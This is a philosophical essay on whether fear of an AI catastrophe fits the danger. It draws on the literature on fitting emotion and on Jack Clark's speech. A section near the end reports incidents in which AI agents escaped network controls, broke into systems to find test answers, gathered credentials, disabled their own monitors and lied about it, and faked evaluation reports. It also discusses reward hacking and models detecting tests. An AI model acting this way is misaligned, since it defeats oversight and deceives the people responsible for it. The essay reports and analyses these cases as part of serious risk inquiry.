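# When Fear of an Uncertain AI Catastrophe Fits the Danger

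## What it means for a fear to fit

In the philosophy of emotion, a fear is fitting when the thing feared really is dangerous. Naar's *The Fittingness of Emotions* quotes a typical example from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni's introduction to the subject: Leonard is afraid of Fido, a friendly and docile dog, and anyone who knows Fido would tell him that his fear is out of place. If Leonard instead feared a dog that had bitten two people this year and had just slipped its leash, his fear might feel exactly the same, but it would be fitting. Whether fear of an AI catastrophe is more like the first fear or the second is harder to tell, partly because we can't ask people who already know the danger.

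In philosophy, an emotion's *formal object* is the evaluative property that something must have for the emotion to fit it. The formal object of fear is danger, that of grief is loss, and that of anger is offense or wrongdoing. The particular object of fear changes from one episode to the next (Fido, a lump under the skin, a letter from the bank), but each must be dangerous for fear of it to fit. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish two ways an emotion can fail to fit, which they call shape and size. Leonard's fear of Fido has the wrong shape because Fido poses no danger. If Fido tended to nip ankles, some fear would have the right shape, but a terror that kept Leonard indoors for a month would have the wrong size. Too little fear would also be the wrong size. How much fear fits a given danger is a separate problem, and a hard one when the danger is both unlikely and enormous.

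A danger has to be likely enough and bad enough, and no measurement fixes where "enough" falls. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms pointed out that people can choke on cherries and that a madman can attack anyone who goes outdoors. If those possibilities made cherries and walks dangerous, everything would be dangerous and the word would be useless. D'Arms imagined a rational alien without emotions. It would see the point of talking about harms and their probabilities, and would adjust its behavior smoothly to both, but it would find it arbitrary to divide a continuum of risk into dangerous and not dangerous. On D'Arms's view, to think a thing dangerous is to think that it merits fear. Two parents can therefore agree on the odds of concussion from heading a soccer ball and still disagree about whether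 heading is dangerous for children, because they disagree about how to feel.

This view is nearly circular. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, remarks that "fear fits what is frightening" doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular fear fits, and prefers a property that can be defined without mentioning fear. That seems right as a method. But D'Arms's example of the parents suggests that even a good probability estimate would settle only part of the question of whether advanced AI is something to be afraid of.

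### Fitting and good to feel

Much of what people say for and against an emotion has no bearing on whether it fits. D'Arms and Jacobson made this point in a 2000 paper that Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, calls canonical, although she disagrees with much of it. A widow may owe it to her children not to fall apart, but her husband's death is no less a sorrow. In another example, which D'Arms gave Scarantino, a person who has to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound should, for the soldier's sake, not feel disgust, but the wound is no less disgusting. D'Arms and Jacobson call the inference from "it would be wrong to feel this" to "this does not fit" the *moralistic fallacy*. Their example with fear is a warrior before a battle that his side must not lose. Fear would not help him fight well, so they think it best to say that the brave warrior is unafraid, even though the situation is fearful.

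An emotion can also be good to feel even when it doesn't fit. Olson's (2023) review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, repeats their example of a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt doesn't fit because he did nothing wrong, but people would rightly admire him for feeling it.

A *reason of the wrong kind* makes an emotion worth having or avoiding without bearing on whether it fits. Bribes are the clearest examples. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay someone a thousand dollars to feel no amusement at a very funny joke, but the offer doesn't make the joke less funny. If the billionaire offered Leonard the same sum to be afraid of Fido, Leonard would have a reason to want the fear, and to work himself up into it if he could, but the money would have no bearing on Fido's temper.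 The same is true of more ordinary reasons. If a fear ruins someone's sleep, that is a prudential reason against it, one that comes from the person's own well-being, and if a fear gets people to take precautions, that is a reason in its favor, but neither reason changes how large the danger is.

Yao accepts that an emotion can be accurate even if it has bad consequences or is morally prohibited, but she rejects the stronger thesis that moral assessment never bears on fit. She defends an Aristotelian view on which people come to feel the right way only if they see and care about the right things, so feeling accurately is a moral achievement as well as an epistemic one. This view has some merit. A person who cares nothing for strangers will not find a threat to them fearsome, and it would be odd to call that a purely intellectual mistake. Blatter allows for a related idea with the example of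 someone who fears losing arbitrary power over other people. If nobody ought to value such power, its likely loss is no danger. But none of this supports the usual form of the fallacy, which is to argue that a fear has no object because it makes people miserable, and Yao does not defend that argument.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of relation fit is. D'Arms and Jacobson treat it as a kind of accuracy. Fear presents the dog as dangerous and fits if the dog is dangerous, much as a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be. Naar thinks this is the wrong model for what people ordinarily mean by an "appropriate" emotion. People say that someone merits admiration or is worthy of love, and counting in favor of a response is different from making it accurate. Someone who sees great value in a saucer of mud makes one mistake, and makes another by wanting it. Admiration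 that rests on misleading evidence can be appropriate from the admirer's standpoint, whereas it makes no clear sense to call an objectively true belief subjectively false. Actions can be appropriate too, though they need not represent anything. An insult may make both anger and retaliation appropriate in what looks like the same way. Naar concludes that fit is a normative relation over and above representation. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, goes further and treats the fitting as a separate normative family, alongside the good and the required. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson's book leaves the nature of fit obscure. Leonard thinks the answer makes no difference, since both camps classify the two dogs the same way. It matters more for a person who sees a danger clearly and feels nothing. That person has misrepresented nothing if fit is only accuracy,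 but may be failing to feel something they ought to feel if fit is a matter of reasons.

### Fear before anyone knows

Suppose Fido's owner, as a joke, has told Leonard that Fido bites. Leonard's fear still does not fit, because Fido is harmless, but Leonard has made no mistake in feeling it. His fear is *warranted*, meaning that it matches the world as his evidence presents it. (Fritz and some others call this subjective fittingness.) A fear can also fit without being warranted. Suppose the dog that bites is black, and Leonard fears it only because he has a superstition about black dogs. His fear then fits by luck.

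When someone fears a dog, the evidence usually soon shows whether the fear fits, because somebody knows the dog. There is no such person to ask about a hazard that nobody has met before. Waiting for the outcome is also a poor test. A man who survives one round of Russian roulette was still in danger, so his fear fit even though no harm came. While a question like this stays open, the useful argument is therefore about warrant, which means what the evidence supports and whether the fear matches it.

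Blatter's argument makes warrant more important still. He takes the formal object of fear to be a probability, strictly between zero and one, of harm to something valued. Reassurance is the right response if harm is impossible, and sadness fits better if the harm has already happened, because it is then a loss. Suppose an investor has put a lot of money into one stock. Her broker rings, sounding unsettled, and says that the market has just crashed, but her phone battery dies before she can hear more. She panics, and almost anyone would call her fear warranted. Yet she knows that her money is either already gone or safe, so it is unclear what probability of harm her fear could be about.

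The relevant probability might be her own credence, meaning her degree of confidence that the money is gone. But then practically every intelligible fear fits, since being afraid of an unknown animal on the path already involves thinking that it may do harm, and fit is no longer a standard that a fear can fail. The probability might instead be the credence that her evidence supports. But then fit and warrant are the same thing, and we can't say that Leonard, whom the owner deceived, had a reasonable but mistaken fear. The remaining candidate is objective chance, a tendency in the world itself. After the crash that chance is zero or one, so her fear cannot fit, and she knows this. On the usual definition, a fear is warranted if the person has good grounds for thinking that it fits. She has conclusive grounds for thinking that hers doesn't, which leads to the paradox of past-directed fear,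 that a fear that looked reasonable has no warrant at all.

One way out is to call the investor's case a freak and say that proper fear concerns the future. Blatter's reply is that the problem does not stay in the past. If the world is deterministic, every future harm also has a chance of exactly zero or one, and someone who knew this would have no warranted fears left. It would be strange if the standing of everybody's fears depended on a question in physics. (He concedes that a determined revisionist could accept the result, and claims only to have shown the price.)

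Davide Bordini and Giuliano Torrengo offer another way out by separating the dangerous event from the harm it may bring. The probability of harm is then the probability that the crash has hit her stock, multiplied by the probability that she will suffer for it if it has. Since the suffering is still to come, she still has something to fear. This works well enough for money, but it works badly for a man who hears that a plane has crashed and does not know whether his mother was on it. If he is a decent son, he fears that she has died, rather than his own future without her, and whether she has died is already settled.

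Blatter's own solution is to define warrant without mentioning fit. A fear is warranted if the evidence justifies a credence in the harm that is neither negligible nor certain. A fear fits if it would still be warranted for the same person under ideal information. If the investor knew the facts, she would feel grief or relief, so her fear is warranted but does not fit, which removes the contradiction. Blatter does not specify how much the ideally informed person knows. If she knows everything, including the future, then no fear ever fits. Blatter prefers a more moderate standard but does not say exactly what it is. Fritz has the same difficulty with anxiety. If we ignore the limits of what a person can know, there may be nothing left that is uncertain in the right way. He responds by confining his argument to the subjective standard.

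Blatter does not write about AI, but people who worry about it are in much the same position as his investor. Whether anyone can make very advanced AI safe may depend on technical facts that already hold but that nobody has discovered. A 10% probability of catastrophe would then reflect ignorance, as the investor's fifty-fifty odds do, rather than chance in the world. On Blatter's account, that would not make the fear any less warranted, so the fact that the catastrophe either will or won't happen is no reason to be calm.

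### Fear, anxiety and worry

The investor's fear will mostly make her want to find a charger. Blatter notes that when the thing feared lies in the past, there is nothing to run from, so the urge to protect what one cares about becomes an urge to find out what happened. Many philosophers would say that the investor is anxious.

Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, characterizes anxiety as an aversive emotional response to *problematic uncertainty*. Vazard and Kurth (2022), in *Apprehending anxiety*, split the phrase into its parts. The person lacks information, and the lack matters because it concerns a possible threat, a challenge or the thwarting of a goal. Not knowing tomorrow's weather on Mars is uncertainty without the problem. Kurth thinks that two mechanisms produce the emotion. A hardwired core makes people sensitive to uncertain threats and prompts unease, caution and the gathering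 of information, while a more flexible control system, which culture and experience shape, influences what counts as threatening and what a person then does about it. (Kurth also requires that there be reason to look further into the threat and to reduce one's exposure to it, a condition that Fritz doubts.)

None of this implies illness or excess. Kurth's favorite example is Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has performed more than 400 brain operations and still gets anxious when deciding whether to cut away more of a tumor at the risk of damaging healthy tissue. Marsh treats the rise in his anxiety as the signal to stop, and puts it down to experience. Anxiety in this sense is also different from a mood. A tired or overwhelmed person may feel a diffuse unease about nothing in particular, and philosophers do not usually ask whether such a mood is correct. It does make people readier to see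 threats, so it may well be how some people become anxious about AI late at night. That would bear on whether they hold the fear for good reasons, but it would not show that the fear fails to fit, just as Leonard's superstition does not make the second dog safe.

Worry is the attitude of being anxious that some particular bad thing will happen or has happened, as when someone worries that the money is gone or that his mother was on the plane. Fear proper looks more like Leonard's reaction to the loose dog. According to Olson, D'Arms and Jacobson hold that the general goal of fear is to avoid a threat, by fleeing, freezing, or kicking and shouting, as the situation demands. But the formal objects of fear in Blatter's account and anxiety in Kurth's are nearly the same, since an uncertain harm to something valued is very close to a problematic uncertainty. The two emotions differ more in what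 they make people do. By that measure, most of what is called fear of AI is worry, because people respond by reading, arguing and asking for estimates, not by running. Ordinary speech calls this fear anyway, which does little harm as long as no one expects it to come with a pounding heart.

Vazard and Kurth discuss a similar case, anxiety about climate change. They cite environmental researchers who judge this anxiety often fitting because the people who feel it are worried about something that really is worrisome. The same reasoning applies to AI only if AI really is worrisome, which is disputed.

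### The catastrophe in question

Here, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. Researchers who think it possible reason roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, including improving AI. Developers train these systems until their behavior looks right, rather than programming their goals directly, and nobody can reliably check how they would behave in situations the training did not cover. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could come to resist correction without anyone intending it. If such systems were by then running much of the economy or the armed forces, people might be unable to take back control. Critics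 dispute every step. Some doubt that such systems would pursue goals in the relevant sense, and others expect developers to find and fix faults as they go, as engineers did with aircraft. Individual researchers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, half-jokingly called p(doom), range from well under 1% to above 90%, though they often refer to different outcomes and time spans.

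## Jack Clark's "appropriate fear": which reasons bear on fit

In October 2025 Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, California. Clark had been a technology journalist and joined OpenAI soon after its founding, before co-founding Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Few people know more about the technology he fears. But much of what he said in support of his fear, and much of what his critics said against it, has no bearing on whether it fits the danger.

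Clark began by recalling that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and took them for creatures that wanted to harm him. When he turned on the light, he found a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. He said that humanity in 2025 is that child, except that the light now shows real creatures, and many people would like to turn it off and go back to sleep. He called himself an optimist, both about how fast AI will improve and about the prospects of getting it to work for people, but also said he was "deeply afraid".

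### What Clark says about the systems

Clark's oldest reason dates from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about an AI agent that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The training rewarded points, and the agent found that it could score by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same target repeatedly. It crashed into walls, caught fire and never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model has the same problem, because its developers want it to be helpful but can only reward something that correlates with helpfulness. He has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he will sell everything and start a new life. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a chatbot in 2025 might have told him he was absolutely right. The boat is good evidence that rewarding a proxy can produce behavior the developers didn't want, but it tells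 us little about how much harm could result, since a boat in a video game can't hurt anyone.

Clark's next reason is situational awareness, meaning behavior that suggests a system can tell what it is and what situation it is in, including whether it is being tested. Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?* reports that Clark circulated a chart on which Anthropic's Opus model scored below 4% on a measure of this and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 12%. Clark said it made no difference to him whether the scores reflected real self-awareness or a kind of play-acting. That seems right, because the awareness matters mainly for what tests can show. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognizing tests, which made it harder for researchers to tell whether it behaved well in general or only under observation.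 This bears on whether calm is warranted, because it weakens one of the main grounds for thinking the danger small, though it may not make the danger any larger.

He also pointed out that AI had begun to help build AI. A few years earlier it had been useless for this, then it sped programmers up a little, and by 2025 it was writing nontrivial parts of the tools and training systems for later models. This bears on danger if it means that systems will improve faster than people can check them. Clark also suggested that a system which helps design its successor may one day have its own ideas about the design. He granted that no system did so yet, and said only that he could not rule it out. That is a weak reason for fear, because nobody can rule out choking on a cherry either, to use D'Arms's example.

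### Reasons for speaking up, and the creature in the dark

A large part of the speech is about what people should do with their fear. Clark wanted his colleagues to admit that they were anxious and to spend more time listening to labor groups and religious leaders. He wanted the public to force companies such as his to publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that misbehave. He also expected a crisis that would let politicians justify more ambitious policies.

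All of this may be good advice, but these are the wrong kind of reasons, and even excellent laws would not show that the alarm behind them was fitting. The schoolteacher's nightmare shows only that people are afraid, which nobody doubts. Transparency bears on the question indirectly. When companies publish what their systems do, other people get evidence that can make their fear or calm better warranted, but that evidence might turn out to be reassuring.

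Clark told his audience that they were sure to lose if they believed the creature wasn't real. If that is true, it gives them a reason to get themselves to believe in the creature, much as Fritz's billionaire gives someone a reason not to be amused. But it doesn't make the creature more likely to exist, so it isn't a reason about danger. They also don't need the belief in order to take precautions, just as people buy smoke alarms without believing that the house is on fire.

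The fear in Clark's bedroom story did not fit, because the light showed only a pile of clothes. A listener could tell the same story about AI and give it the same ending. So the image can strengthen a fear or get somebody to look, but it can't show what they will find. Clark's other image, of a hammer that comes off a production line and remarks that it is a hammer, works in the same way.

By using the word "creature", Clark implies that nobody can fully explain or predict these systems. One critic whom Ingram quotes objects that Clark is mystifying engineered tools that predict the next piece of text, as their makers intended. The critic adds that nobody calls air travel or the stock market mystical just because no single person can foresee everything they will do. The objection is relevant, because if AI systems did only what their makers intended, Clark's point about the boat would fail.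 But the stock market example works against the critic, because the market crashes without being mysterious, and people with their savings in it have something to fear.

### The charge of fear-mongering

The best-known reply to Clark came from David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Here the idea is that a rich company can afford to comply with rules that would sink a small competitor. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said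 that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, had made a more general case in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter he published in The Batch at Halloween 2024, about a year before Clark's speech. Ng thinks AI companies can gain in several ways from frightening people. They can push governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. They can impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear also attracts attention easily, lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviors, and creates a market for firms that help others comply with new rules. Ng also describes a subtler process that needs no dishonesty, in which someone gives a mild warning, receives praise for it, gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

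Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic and all of Ng's incentives are at work, that doesn't change how dangerous the systems are. Motives have no bearing on whether fear fits the danger, just as the joke played by Fido's owner has no bearing on whether Fido is dangerous. Ingram was probably right to admire Clark's candor, but Clark's sincerity has no bearing on fit either, since people are often sincerely afraid of harmless dogs.

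Motive can matter to warrant, however, if the fear rests on somebody's word. A roofer who wants work might tell a householder that the roof is about to fall in. If he might well have said the same about a sound roof, his warning gives the householder little evidence of danger. For illustration, suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to the claim that some AI system is dangerous, and an expert would warn about it 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. A warning then raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 4:9, a credence of about 31%. If the expert stands to gain from alarm and would warn 60% of the time about a safe system, the same warning raises the credence only to about 13%. If the expert would warn 80% of the time in either case, the credence stays at 10%.

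Discrediting a witness removes only what the testimony added, so the probability does not fall below 10%. Arguments from motive often miss this. The listener still has whatever other evidence there was, and has learned nothing in favor of safety. If the roofer has brought photographs of rotten beams, or the householder can climb into the attic and look, the roofer's motive hardly matters. Clark's boat example is something like a photograph, because anyone can understand why the agent behaved as it did. His statement that he is sure the pile of clothes is coming to life is testimony, and a listener may reasonably discount it.

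Either side can question the other's motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, observed that it is convenient for people who want faster AI development to treat talk of safety as a commercial tactic. Clark also questioned his opponents' motives when he said in his speech that some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. Even if they are, AI could still be just a tool. Ng seems to see this difficulty, since he concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and says he would rather argue about the merits of a policy, which matter most. Fear of AI is also better judged by the reasons for it than by the motives of the people who express it.

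### Skynet and the finite pool of worry

A fear can also be too strong even if nobody spread it for gain. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that an AI far beyond human abilities is possible and that it could drive humanity extinct. But they argue that people worry about this threat too much because it has *charisma*, a word they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers credit them with superhuman powers. Their main example is Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Climate change lacks this charisma because, they write, it mostly means bad weather and bumpy flights for people in rich countries.

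They distinguish intrinsic causes of a change in worry, which are new evidence about the threat, from extrinsic causes, which are everything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects people and brings down civilization, is an extrinsic cause. It may frighten viewers, but it isn't evidence that the fungus can live in mammals. A careful paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause, and a good reason to worry more.

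This useful distinction bears on warrant. Someone whose only ground for fearing AI is *Terminator 2* resembles the man who fears the biting dog because it is black. Agar and Vilaça also want to conclude that worry about AI takes worry away from climate change, where it is more needed. That follows only if films and similar influences have raised worry about AI above what the danger merits, worry about one threat reduces worry about others, and climate change is one of the threats people worry about less as a result.

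They do not establish that the level of worry is too high. To do that, they would need to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it might come, which they expressly decline to do. They also can't infer that people worry too much from what caused the worry, because by their own account a film that contains no evidence can bring worry closer to the right level. *The Day After Tomorrow* showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, and still made people more concerned about a real problem. *Terminator* might have done the same for AI, but one would have to know the size of the danger to tell.

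The second premise comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who wrote in 2010 that people have a "finite pool of worry". In support, Agar and Vilaça quote a passage about attention, which is scarce and which nobody can save or borrow. Attention plausibly runs out because there are only so many hours in a day, but worry need not run out with it. A person could think about climate change for only five minutes a week and be very worried the whole time. Agar and Vilaça present no measurements of their own to show that people who came to worry more about AI came to worry less about the climate. A single survey would not settle this, because some people worry more than others about everything. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Agar and Vilaça also weaken the premise by allowing that people might enlarge the pool by worrying more, and by noting that 8.1 billion people can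 divide the work, so someone looking for a cancer treatment may leave the climate to others.

Even if people have a fixed amount of worry, worry about AI might displace worry about money or football without reducing worry about the climate. And if every premise were true, the argument would show only that people should redirect some of their worry. That is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether fear of AI fits the danger. A patient with two serious illnesses has reason to fear both, even if she can bear to think about only one.

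### What AI agents did in 2026

Agar and Vilaça counted ChatGPT's achievements as an intrinsic cause for worrying "a bit more". They did not think it had brought Skynet much closer, partly because the web text that language models train on would not contain nuclear launch codes. Since then, developers have published a good deal of evidence about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and do not depend only on their training text.

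In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left messages for one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorized, but carried on. In many cases the break-in gained them nothing, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted.

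This is the same kind of failure as the boat's, and OpenAI uses the boat to illustrate its account. Cheating became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), explains that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. Unlike the boat agent in 2016, this agent went outside the environment it was given. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small instance of a step in the argument for catastrophe, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

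Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, in tests that it ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. A faulty configuration in the outside test environment connected the models to the internet, although, according to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no connection. That makes the behavior less sinister, but it also means that a model may do real damage because it mistakes the real world for a test, which is the reverse of the problem that Clark raised. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports three incidents, spanning six runs, in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is somewhat reassuring, but it might have been higher if every run had given the models the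 chance to gain such access.

Two cases from October 2026 bear on oversight more directly. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that, during internal coding jobs, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and another removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence in following instructions, but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The evidence supports a fear that oversight can fail for quite ordinary reasons, but not a fear that these agents were trying to escape it.

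On Clark's point about successors, Forlini reports that OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models' work. One grader did not consistently object when a model took hospital data from a government website without permission, and another tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. So AI systems already help to shape and check other AI systems, sometimes badly.

Better average behavior doesn't remove the worry, because a model that misbehaves less often but can do more harm when it does may be safer or more dangerous than its predecessor. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but said in the same report that the model's greater skill made it more capable of working around restrictions.

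The incentives Ng describes apply to these disclosures as much as to Clark's speech, since a company may not mind people knowing how powerful its models are. But outsiders can check the disclosures. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published a report. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, which involved an Anthropic model and occurred in the Institute's own testing. Some of the increase in reported cases may come from companies looking harder, which would make the increase a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing.

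The incidents support the early steps of the argument for catastrophe much better than the last step. Critics who expect developers to find and fix faults as they go can point out that OpenAI shut the agents out and quarantined the model. But they have to explain the delays. Forlini counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of which the company discovered or disclosed only months afterward. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were using their second message board. OpenAI had wiped the first a few days earlier while repairing the service that held it, before the people in charge of the repair understood what it was.

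## The Terrible Lottery: how small a chance can make worry fit

Someone could accept everything that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about their agents and still think that the last step, from misbehaving software to the end of humanity, is very unlikely. Whether that person should worry depends on how small the chance of a bad outcome can be before worry stops making sense. Fritz considers this question using an imaginary lottery. Somebody has entered you against your will by mixing a slip of paper with your name on it with 999 blank ones. Nothing happens if a blank slip comes out, but if yours does, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement.

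Most people would be anxious before the draw even though the chance of losing is only 0.1%, and it would be strange to tell them they were mistaken. Fritz thinks some anxiety, though perhaps very little, would still be fitting with 99,999 blank slips, when the chance is 0.001%. He invites anyone who doubts this to imagine a worse penalty. By "fitting" he here means warranted.

### Bad and unsettled

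Fritz explains the lottery with what he calls the Simple View. Anxiety about an outcome is warranted if the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. The lottery meets both conditions, but so do many other things. Fritz may get cancer, his country may be at war within a year, and he or his family may lose their jobs in a slump. Grief and anger require a person to first learn of a loss or a wrong, but anyone can find new grounds for anxiety just by thinking of what might go wrong.

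That may look like a reason to reject the view, since a person who worried about all of it would have a wretched life. In a later paper, Fritz (2022), in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, replies that the fault in such a life would lie in the person's general dispositions rather than in any single worry. Nobody has time to appreciate every beautiful thing either, and the ones we walk past are no less beautiful. (Whether people are at fault for not feeling a warranted anxiety is a further question.)

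It is harder to say what counts as unsettled. If any chance above zero is enough, a person could be warranted in worrying that he will choke on each of D'Arms's cherries, or that Bigfoot, the legendary ape of the North American woods, will murder him tonight. Fritz thinks the Bigfoot murder is too exotic to worry about, so he needs a definition that counts the lottery as unsettled but not the murder.

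### Two thresholds

On the *Possibility Threshold*, which Fritz finds in the work of Matthew Benton and others, a person's evidence leaves room for worry whenever, as far as she can tell, the bad thing might or might not happen, however small the chance. On Fritz's own *Suspension Threshold*, her evidence leaves room for worry only if it would be rational for her to suspend judgment. By this he means having an intermediate confidence that is neither belief nor disbelief, rather than putting off the question.

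Suppose a baseball fan has worried all season that his team will miss the playoffs. The team then clinches a place, and he confirms the news with every reliable source he can find. If he still worries that they haven't made it, his worry is misplaced. Most philosophers are *fallibilists*, who hold that people can know things even though some possibility of error remains. A fallibilist will say that the fan knows his team has made the playoffs, even though there is a tiny chance that all his sources are mistaken. On the Possibility Threshold, his worry can still fit because of that tiny chance. On the Suspension Threshold it can't, because it would be irrational to keep an open mind about a result that all his sources have confirmed.

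A defender of the Possibility Threshold can avoid this by giving up fallibilism, and Benton thinks we should. He points out that there is something wrong with hoping that John is in his office while knowing that he isn't. If any chance made hope reasonable, and knowledge left a chance of error, nothing would be wrong with this. Benton concludes that knowledge leaves no chance of error. Fritz concludes instead that some chances are too slim for either hope or worry. He knows that Bigfoot hasn't discovered a cure for cancer. He could be wrong about that, as he could about nearly anything, but it would be silly to hope that Bigfoot has. Fritz's view seems better, since Benton would have us revise our view of nearly all knowledge to keep a principle about hope for which he gives little argument.

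### What is special about lotteries

Benton's best evidence comes from lotteries. It seems reasonable to hope that a ticket will win however many tickets there are, which suggests that no chance is too slim for hope. Fritz answers that lotteries make it rational to suspend judgment even when a win is very unlikely. One explanation is that your evidence is purely statistical. You know how many tickets there are, but you would know the same if yours were about to win, and evidence of that kind may not justify an outright belief that it will lose. Another is that just thinking about a lottery makes the possibility of error hard to ignore.

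Whether a chance warrants worry depends on more than its size. Newspapers probably misprint baseball scores more often than once in 100,000 times, but a fan who reads that his team won can simply believe it. A misprint would need an explanation, while the draw of an unlikely slip from a hat would not. So a chance of one in 100,000 might warrant worry in one case while a larger chance fails to warrant it in another. Fritz leaves open the possibility that the threshold may vary with the kind of evidence, how salient an error is, and what is at stake.

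Fritz takes an example about stakes from Jessica Brown. Liz knows that she was born in England. She unwisely accepts a bet that pays her £1 if she was and takes her home if she wasn't. It seems reasonable for her to worry while she waits for the result, though she has no new evidence about her birthplace. Fritz thinks it would also be rational for her to start keeping an open mind and to take seriously the thought that her parents lied to her. (He adds that a person who offers such bets may not be trustworthy.) But if we insist that it would still be irrational for her to doubt that she will keep her home, he thinks we lose our reason for calling the worry warranted. Being alert to expensive mistakes may be useful, but that is the wrong kind of reason for calling worry warranted.

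On Fritz's account, high stakes can make it rational to keep an open mind where we would otherwise have made up our minds, but they aren't enough on their own to make a possibility worth worrying about. If they were, Bigfoot would become worth worrying about as soon as we imagined him planning to destroy the world. The common claim that even the tiniest chance of extinction is worth worrying about is therefore only partly right.

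### A lottery, a Bigfoot story or neither

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most careful statements of the case for an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

- Powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals will become possible and affordable to build.
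- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Making such systems safe will be much harder than making flawed ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the flawed ones will seek power over people in ways that do great damage.
- This will go on until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. They multiply to about 5%. (He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.)

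The risk of AI catastrophe isn't much like a lottery. Nobody has worked out the odds by counting slips, and each of the six numbers is a judgment about how companies, machines and governments will behave. If AI did take control from humanity, much about how it happened would need explaining, and some of the explanation might already be visible. So someone with a minute credence in AI catastrophe can't defend her worry just by pointing out that people worry about lotteries with worse odds.

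*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the risk to that of alien invasion, which governments don't worry much about. But if estimates of AI risk are unreliable, very low ones are unreliable too. We also have better reasons to dismiss Bigfoot than an AI catastrophe. People have spent decades looking for a large ape in forests full of hikers and cameras, and have found nothing. By contrast, several companies are openly trying to build the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, and some of their agents have already got around the controls on them. The later premises are stranger, because nobody has seen anything like what they describe.

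I think a dam of a new design is a closer comparison. There are no statistics on how often such dams fail, but engineers can examine the parts. If all the parts look sound, the engineers may simply believe that the dam will hold. If some parts don't, the engineers should keep an open mind about whether it will.

### One in five million

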